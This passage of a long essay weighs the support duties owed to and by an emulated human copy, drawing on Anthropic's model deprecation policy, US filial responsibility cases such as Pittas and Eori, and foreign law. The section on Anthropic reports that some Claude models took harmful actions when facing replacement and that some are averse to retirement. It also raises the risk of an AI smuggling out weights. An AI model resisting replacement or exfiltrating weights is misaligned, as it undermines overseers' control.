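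Ana-2's age would be hard to state. If Ana was 35 when the laboratory scanned her, Ana-2 could count as 35 or as a newborn on her first day. A host that ran her at ten times ordinary speed would give her 18 years of experience in under 22 months. A developer that wanted to escape its duty could start her, pause her the next day and wait for her eighteenth birthday. Keeping her paused for those 18 years would cost $4,320, at $20 a month, compared with $432,000 to run her for the same period.

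Counting the time Ana-2 experiences would prevent that trick, but the developer could still save money by running her slowly while computing prices fell. A law could prevent both by counting only the months in which the developer paid to run her at ordinary speed, and by letting her refuse to run more slowly.

Eighteen years is roughly how long a person takes to grow up, but Ana-2 already remembers growing up, so even a reliable clock would not measure Ana-2's progress toward adulthood. The better argument for a time limit is that the developer needs to know the most it could owe before an insurer or bonding company will cover it.

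### Anthropic's policy on retired models

The nearest existing practice for AI systems is a company policy rather than legislation. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, covers what happens when the company stops offering a model. The table compares those commitments, and the notice period from Anthropic's list of retirements, with the questions Anthropic left open.

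| Subject | What Anthropic promised | What it did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To keep those of all publicly released models, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least the company's lifetime | To keep them after the company closes |
| Access | At least 60 days' notice before a public model retires | To keep the model running |
| Preferences | To interview each model about its use and its successors, and keep a record | To act on its answers |

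Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. The fourth reason, which the company offered "most speculatively", is that a model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic does not keep every model running, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, attributes that cost to the need to keep each old model compatible with the company's current systems, and to either hold machines ready for it or start it slowly whenever somebody sends a request.

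Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Opus 3 had expressed an interest in writing outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them.

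Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retiring it partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and it did not commit to doing the same for other models. It retired seven more during 2026 and has announced that Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027. Requests to retired models normally fail, although Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. A law for copies could not select them by popularity, because popular copies are the most likely to find somebody else to pay.

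Critics disagree about whether the policy does too little or rests on a mistake. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. But Anthropic had written that addressing this aversion was partly a matter of training models to relate to retirement more positively, so the lower aversion may just reflect that training. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, favours archiving the weights but dismisses the welfare reasons because he regards current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". The Decoder reports a related complaint that the public can hardly tell philosophical caution from marketing.

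One limit of the policy would matter for Ana-2. A model's weights do not record what a particular copy has learned in use, so keeping only the weights would be like keeping Ana's scan and discarding the record of everything that had happened to Ana-2 since. Anyone who owed Ana-2 storage would have to keep her latest state.

The other limit is that answers in an interview may depend on who is asking. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral sentiments about its retirement, but some users described far more distress in their own conversations with it. Mowshowitz doubts that either setting reveals the model's real preferences. Ana-2 might likewise answer a developer's employee differently from someone else if asked whether she was content for her support to end, so her own representative should ask her.

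### How each ending would work for Ana-2

The following rules are proposals. They concern only the cost of running her.

| Ending for a child | Rule for Ana-2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed age | A maximum term, counted in months of ordinary speed that the developer has paid for |
| Leaving parental control | No effect |
| Lasting incapacity | No maximum term if the copying itself damaged her ability to work |
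| Education | Support continues while she retrains, within the maximum term |
| Self-sufficiency | Support ends after she has paid her own way for long enough |
| Payer's death | No effect, because a fund takes over |

*Roe* would be a dangerous precedent for copies. If rejecting the developer's control ended Ana-2's support, she would have to obey or stop running. She would then be as helpless as the daughter whose case the New York judges were careful to distinguish from *Roe*.

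A steady income is the best reason to end running support, but one good month should not be enough. An immigration sponsor's obligation under the affidavit lasts until the immigrant has credit for 40 quarters of work, and a similar period would suit Ana-2. Under a minimum-income rule, the developer would pay nothing in the months that counted towards that period.

The case is harder if a copy's skills become obsolete. The Florence judges held that a shortage of jobs is different from an inability to support oneself, and that parental support would otherwise turn into insurance. They pointed out that the music teacher's father had lost his own livelihood too. A developer has less reason to object to acting as an insurer, since it can buy cover before it orders a copy and may have helped cause the shortage by ordering a thousand of them. But if newer AI systems made most copies unemployable,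 and support lasted as long as a copy was out of work, it would hardly ever end. The maximum term should therefore apply to a copy whose skills are obsolete, but not to one that the developer has damaged.

Retraining would be worth paying for within that term. The New Jersey factors apply fairly well here, especially the cost of the course, Ana-2's aptitude and what the developer led her to expect. A judge should also consider how long the new skill is likely to stay useful, a question that matters less for an 18-year-old choosing a degree.

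An immigration sponsor's duty ends when the sponsor dies, and Anthropic guarantees its promise to preserve model weights only for as long as the company exists. But a company can choose to dissolve, and a developer with many copies to support would have a reason to do so. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could commit now to passing the weights to somebody else if it closes. For Ana-2, the money for upkeep would have to be passed on along with the data.

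### Ending running support but keeping storage

A 21-year-old whose parents stop paying may have to move to a cheaper room. If the maximum term expired while Ana-2 was out of work, she would lose consciousness within the month. If the host also deleted her data, no later job or benefactor could help her.

This difference supports ending the duty to run her separately from the duty to store her. A developer that has paid to run her for years can fairly say it has given her a start in life, but it has a much weaker case for destroying her to save $20 a month on storage. It could also meet the storage duty in advance by paying about $8,240 into a fund when the host first starts her. It would then owe more for storage only if the fund fell short.

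Italian law offers a partial precedent, because the larger duty of maintenance ends with self-reliance while the smaller duty to meet basic needs (*alimenti*) continues. But an Italian who lives on *alimenti* still eats, sees friends and can look for work. Storage preserves Ana-2's chance of a life, but she can do nothing while stored. The law should therefore not let a developer use storage as a cheap substitute for running her. Otherwise, a company could order copies freely, use each one for a week and then store it.

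### Does storage only postpone the decision?

A critic could object that a copy stored for 500 years and then deleted has had no more life than one deleted immediately. On this view, indefinite storage postpones the decision about whether to support Ana-2 and leaves it to people who never knew her.

Ana-2 could become affordable to run if she is stored for long enough, though. If computing prices fell by 20 per cent a year, the monthly cost of running her would fall from $1,980 to about $23 after 20 years, only a little more than it costs to store her now. A charity, a descendant of Ana's or a modest savings account could then support her. Prices may not fall that far, but deleting her would save very little and rule out running her later.

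The objection is stronger if nobody has to check on her again. A stored copy cannot apply for jobs or notice that prices have fallen, and an archive that receives its money automatically has no reason to wake her. The law could require it to run her for one day a year at ordinary speed. Each day would cost about $65, so a fund of roughly $2,200 earning 3 per cent after inflation could pay for this indefinitely. On that day her representative could tell her about job offers and prices, and she could ask to move to another host, return to storage or end her life.

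Ana-2 would experience those days as consecutive. After she had lived through a month of them, Ana and her friends would be 30 years older. Ana-2 might prefer to wake once a decade, or only when somebody could afford to run her, and the choice should be hers.

Storage also carries risks. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines Anthropic discovering after release that one of its models can help people build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because a thief could take them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that the company should not have promised to preserve weights. A reader replied that the company could keep them offline in a secure facility for researchers to study, and set a date for deleting them.

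The danger Haggstrom describes justifies an exception to the duty of storage only for copies that pose that danger. If offline storage would not contain it, a court could order deletion after hearing from the copy's representative. The theft of an emulated human like Ana-2 would mainly threaten her, since the thief could run her in secret as often as they liked. If her archive became insecure and no safer one would accept her, she might reasonably prefer deletion. Her representative should therefore ask her before each return to storage what she would want in that case.

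## Laws that make children support their parents

A copy might also have to support its original. Ana could be old and poor while Ana-2 still earns a salary. About half of American states have filial responsibility laws, which can require adult children to support a needy parent. Courts seldom enforce them, but a Pennsylvania court used one to hold a man liable for his mother's nursing home bill of nearly $93,000.

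### The nursing-home bill in Pittas

In September 2007 John Pittas's mother entered a Pennsylvania nursing home after a car accident. She moved to Greece in March 2008 and left much of her bill unpaid. The company that ran the home sued Pittas in May 2008, according to Midpage's *Health Care & Retirement Corp. of America v. Pettas* (2012). Arbitrators sided with him, but after a three-day trial a judge ordered him to pay $92,943.41. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the judgment on 7 May 2012. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to hear a further appeal in *Health Care & Retirement Corporation of America v. Pittas* (2013).

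Cozen O'Connor's *What Do You Mean I am Responsible for Mom and Dad's Nursing* explains that the company did not have to show that Pittas had done anything wrong. He argued that the court should first have considered his mother's husband, her two other children and her pending application for Medicaid, the public programme that covers most nursing-home residents. The court said the statute did not require this. He could have brought his relatives into the case himself, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Son Liable for Mother's Nursing Home Bill Under Filial Responsibility Law*.

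One lawyer interviewed in WHYY's *Nursing homes ask adult children to pay up for parents* said Pittas's case didn't sound like a support case, because the company was collecting an old debt. Pittas's money could no longer buy his mother any care there. If a similar law applied to copies, a host could delete Ana-2 and then bill Ana for the unpaid upkeep, so only future upkeep should count as support.

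### Need, means and abandonment

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Relatives' liability; procedure* makes the spouse, children and parents of an "indigent person" responsible for that person's care. Anyone with an interest in the care, such as a nursing home, can sue. The judge sets the amount without a formula, and can jail a relative for up to six months for deliberately disobeying the order to pay.

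The statute does not define indigence. Courts ask whether parents can pay for their own care, not whether they are destitute. Pittas's mother, for example, had an income of about $1,000 a month. A relative who lacks "sufficient financial ability" owes nothing, but Pittas had a net income of more than $85,000, according to Tucker Arensberg's *Filial support is alive and well for those who receive care*. Children also owe nothing to a parent who abandoned them for ten years of their childhood.

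A later case depended on all of these tests. Dolly Eori was 90 and had cancer and dementia. Social Security paid her $1,789 a month, but paid carers alone cost $1,722, and her son Joseph, who lived with her, estimated that nappies, cleaning and hygiene cost another $1,000. He made up the difference. Her daughter agreed to pay $400 a month, but her other son, Joshua Ryan, refused. The trial judge ordered Joshua to pay $400 too, and Panella (2015), in *Eori v. Eori*, affirmed the order on the basis of the trial judge's opinion.

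Ryan said that his mother had no unpaid bills and spent money on luxuries. The judge answered that people can be indigent without being in debt, and did not think it excessive for a woman of 90 to visit a salon. Ryan's plumbing company paid him $60,000 a year, and he and his wife owned a Mercedes and a Corvette, so the judge did not believe he was too poor to help. Ryan also testified that his mother had been abusive and often absent, and that his grandmother had done more to care for him. He lost on that point because he could not show that his mother had left for ten years.

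Pennsylvania's statute also requires parents to support adult children who are in need. In *Melmark v. Schutt* (2019), the state's Supreme Court applied it to the parents of a disabled adult son. A version for copies could therefore make either Ana or Ana-2 support the other, depending on who was in need.

### How Germany and Singapore limit the duty

German law makes parents and children support each other throughout life. But since January 2020, a welfare office that pays for a parent's care can recover the money only from a child whose gross income is more than €100,000 a year. The office presumes that a child's income is below this threshold unless it has evidence to the contrary. The threshold applies to each child separately and excludes a spouse's income. The same threshold protects the parents of adults who need care.

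The civil duty still exists below the threshold, so the rule mainly moves the cost from ordinary families to taxpayers. A small pay rise that crosses the threshold can also expose a child to a large claim. Pittas's income might have been above or below such a threshold.

Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act lets people aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves adequately claim a monthly allowance or a lump sum from their children through a special tribunal. The parties must try conciliation before the tribunal hears the claim. The tribunal then considers what the parent needs and what the child can afford after supporting their own spouse and children, and it can divide the amount among several children. It can reduce or dismiss the claim of a parent who abandoned, abused or neglected the child. Since a 2023 amendment, parents with a record of such treatment have needed the tribunal's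 permission to apply.

Conciliation would have an advantage over a lawsuit for Ana and Ana-2, because two people who remember the same childhood may be able to agree on help that no court could order. The German threshold would exempt a copy on an ordinary wage but not one that had become rich.

### How often American courts enforce these laws

In July 2025, 27 states had filial responsibility laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by SmartAsset. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 429* (2025) repealed one such law, which made it a crime not to support parents who were sick or unable to work. If the count included North Carolina, the number in 2026 would be 26.

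Cases under these laws are rare. A Pennsylvania legislator exaggerated, however, when she wrote that only her state had enforced such a law in the past 25 years (Heartland Daily News), since North Dakota's highest court held a son liable in 2013 (AARP, 2013). According to ElderLawAnswers, experts expected a wave of cases after Congress made Medicaid harder to get in 2005, but it never came. Public Health Post's *Shifting the Costs of Nursing Home Care* warns that the roughly $1 trillion in Medicaid cuts that Congress passed in 2025 could revive the laws.

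Nursing homes that pursue relatives rely more often on contracts than on filial-support laws. In late 2023 the National Consumer Law Center and Justice in Aging surveyed advocates for consumers and older people. Of the 74 who answered a question about lawsuits against third parties, 55 per cent had seen claims for breach of contract and 8 per cent had seen claims for filial support. The survey did not count the cases themselves. Many of the contracts were admission forms that relatives had signed as the "responsible party", sometimes thinking they were only giving an emergency contact. Federal law forbids nursing homes to require a relative to personally guarantee payment as a condition of admission.

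A host could trap Ana in the same way by asking her to sign a form as Ana-2's contact person. A law for copies should include a similar ban to protect originals who did not order the copy.

### Why a grown child might owe anything

In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979), the philosopher Jane English argued that grown children owe their parents nothing, if owing means repaying a debt. If Max asks his neighbour Nina to take in his mail, he owes her a similar favour later. Children never asked for their upbringing, so it is not a favour of this kind. English still thought that grown children ought to do a great deal for parents they love, as friends do for each other. In her view, how much they ought to do depends on what the parent needs and the child can manage, not on how much the parent once sacrificed, and these duties end if the friendship ends.

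Simon Keller, in *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006), agreed that the debt theory fails. He also doubted that gratitude explains why children should do so much for their parents, since people can usually show gratitude with far less. He objected to the friendship theory because friends may drift apart without doing anything wrong, while most people would judge a son who lost interest in his mother more harshly. Keller based the duty on "special goods", which parents and children can get only from each other. For example, a mother may want to share in her daughter's life and see something of herself continue in it. A kind stranger could provide her medical care but not that.

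Neither philosopher was writing about copies. Applying their theories to Ana and Ana-2 gives these results.

| Ground | What would create a duty between Ana and Ana-2 | Would it cover living costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | A loan or favour that one requested from the other | Up to the value of what she received |
| Gratitude | A sacrifice that one made for the other's sake | Some help, but not open-ended support |
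| Friendship | A relationship that they both keep up | Yes, while it lasts |
| Special goods | Something that only the other can give | Not directly, since anyone's money will do |

Under the debt and gratitude theories, Ana and Ana-2 may both owe support to Ana's elderly mother for their upbringing. Ana did not raise Ana-2, who remembers Ana's mother sitting up with her through a fever. Ana did earn the qualifications that Ana-2 now uses, but Ana-2 remembers studying for them too and has little reason to feel that someone else did the work for her.

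Friendship is the best of the four grounds for support in both directions, because it does not depend on who came first, but it is also the hardest to write into law. A court can't order two people to remain friends, and making friends liable for each other's support would discourage contact, as liability can between a sperm donor and a child.

### When Ana grows old

Suppose Ana-2 earns $3,000 a month and spends $2,000 on her upkeep. Ana, now 80, needs a nursing home. The median cost of a single room in the United States was $108,405 a year in 2021, or about $9,000 a month. Ana could easily meet Pennsylvania's test of need, but Ana-2 has only $1,000 a month to spare. If a judge ordered her to pay more than that, her host would eventually pause her. Any duty to support Ana would have to leave Ana-2 enough for her own upkeep and some savings for when she loses her job.

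Even the $1,000 is hard to justify as a legal debt. *Older people and filial support laws* observes that older people rarely seek compelled support, and that they may lose the dignity of choosing how to live and still be lonely. Ana might get more from Ana-2's company than from her money. If Ana has dementia, Ana-2 could tell the nurses which song calms her and who is in her old photographs, which is a special good in Keller's sense. But Ana-2's knowledge stops at the scan, so she would be a poor judge of what Ana came to want in the 45 years since.

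Ana might want a firmer promise. She could resolve before the scan that whichever of them does better will look after the other, but a contract needs two parties, and Ana-2 won't exist yet. Ana-2 will remember making the resolution and may feel bound by it. To make it enforceable, they would have to sign an agreement after the copying, with separate lawyers. Ana-2 should not have to sign while Ana is paying for her hosting, because Ana-2 could hardly refuse.

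### When Ana-2 loses her job

Suppose Ana is rich and Ana-2 is out of work. If a developer ordered Ana-2 and still has to top up her income, it should pay before anyone asks Ana to. The case is harder once the developer's duty has ended. Under a rule like Pennsylvania's, Ana would have to pay merely because she was the closest thing Ana-2 had to a parent and could afford it.

Requiring an original to support her copy under a filial duty would undo any protection the law had given her if she never asked for the copy. A woman who did not have to pay when a laboratory copied her without permission could be billed 20 years later because she had done well in business. If she ordered the copy herself, her order is already a reason to charge her, and a filial duty adds nothing. A family statute for copies should therefore leave out the original's duty to support her copy, even though a mutual duty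 might look fair.

### Savings that both remember earning

Ana-2 can object that she is not Ana's descendant. A daughter who asks her rich mother for money wants money that her mother earned, but Ana-2 remembers working the night shifts that earned Ana's savings. Only Ana has the password to the account.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, in whatever body. If he is right, Ana-2's connection to the woman who worked those shifts is about as good as Ana's. A court would probably start from the name on the account. It could also say that remembering work is different from having done it, and that Ana remained the account holder after she was scanned.

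Suppose Ana had $240,000 on the day of the copying. Half of that would pay for five years of Ana-2's upkeep. Divorce courts already separate property claims from support claims, since they divide what a couple owns and may also order one spouse to support the other. Ana-2's property claim would be fixed on her first day and would end once Ana had paid it. It would not grow if Ana later became a millionaire, or disappear if Ana-2 found a good job. The same reasoning would not give an elderly Ana a share of Ana-2's later wages, because those were never Ana's money.

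If copying alone creates the claim, a thief who copied Ana once would cost her half her savings. If the thief made 1,024 copies, an equal division would leave Ana and each copy with about $234, enough to run a copy for three and a half days. A person should not lose her property because somebody else duplicated her memories. The law could instead let Ana keep her savings and make the unauthorised copier pay each copy what she would have received if she were the only copy.

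If Ana orders the copy, it is reasonable to ask her to divide her savings between herself and Ana-2 before the scan. An independent adviser could ask her to choose the split as though she might wake up as either woman. She may still favour the original, so a statute could give Ana-2 a minimum share, perhaps enough for a year's upkeep, and let Ana allocate the rest.

If Ana-2 claims half the savings because she remembers earning them, Ana can reply that they both remember taking out the student loan. A fair division would subtract debts first. But if Ana owed more than she owned, she alone should owe the shortfall, because the lender agreed to deal with one borrower and Ana-2 would otherwise start life in debt.

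### Copies as siblings

If Ana-2 has a sister copy, Ana-3, the two might share any duty to Ana. In Pennsylvania, the nursing home could pursue Pittas alone and leave him to involve his relatives. The same approach would be hard on Ana-2, who might not know how many other copies existed or which countries they ran in. A court should make each copy liable only for her own share, based on what she can afford. It should also count care as a contribution, as the Eori family's case suggests. Joseph was his mother's main carer and also covered her shortfall, so asking each child for the same amount of money would have been unfair to him.

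This duty is easier to meet when there are many copies. A nursing-home bill of $9,000 a month, split among 1,024 copies, is less than $9 each. But Ana could then order a thousand copies to support her in old age, and anyone who thought copies should serve their originals would approve. A legislature could remove this incentive by giving an original no legal claim to support from copies she had ordered, though they could still choose to help her.

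Copies might also be asked to support one another. Italian law includes siblings in its duty to meet relatives' basic needs, but Pennsylvania does not list them as responsible relatives. Siblings can insure each other fairly well because they usually have different jobs and run short of money in different years. A thousand copies of the same contract lawyer would probably lose their work in the same month, so none could help the others. An outside insurer with many kinds of customer would protect them better.

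### An original who abandoned her copy

Pennsylvania's abandonment defence would need rewriting for a copy. Ana-2 had no childhood of her own, and the required ten years of abandonment is far too long when a host can pause her after one missed payment. The first question should be whether Ana owed Ana-2 any duty. If a laboratory copied Ana without permission and she wanted nothing to do with the copy, she broke no promise by staying away.

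But if Ana ordered the copy and then stopped paying, she should lose any claim to support from Ana-2, unless she stopped because she could no longer afford the payments. Ana-2 would find it easier to prove that Ana stopped paying than Joshua Ryan found it to prove his mother's absences, since the host's records would show who paid and when the payments ended.

A Pennsylvania bill reproduced by LegiPlex (2025) would add another defence, for adult children who had no contact with the parent in the ten years before the parent needed support. This defence fits English's view that the duties of friendship end with the friendship. But the bill would also excuse a child who ignored a loving parent's letters for ten years. For Ana and Ana-2, a tribunal like Singapore's should be able to ask which one ended the contact, and whether the other was paused at the time.
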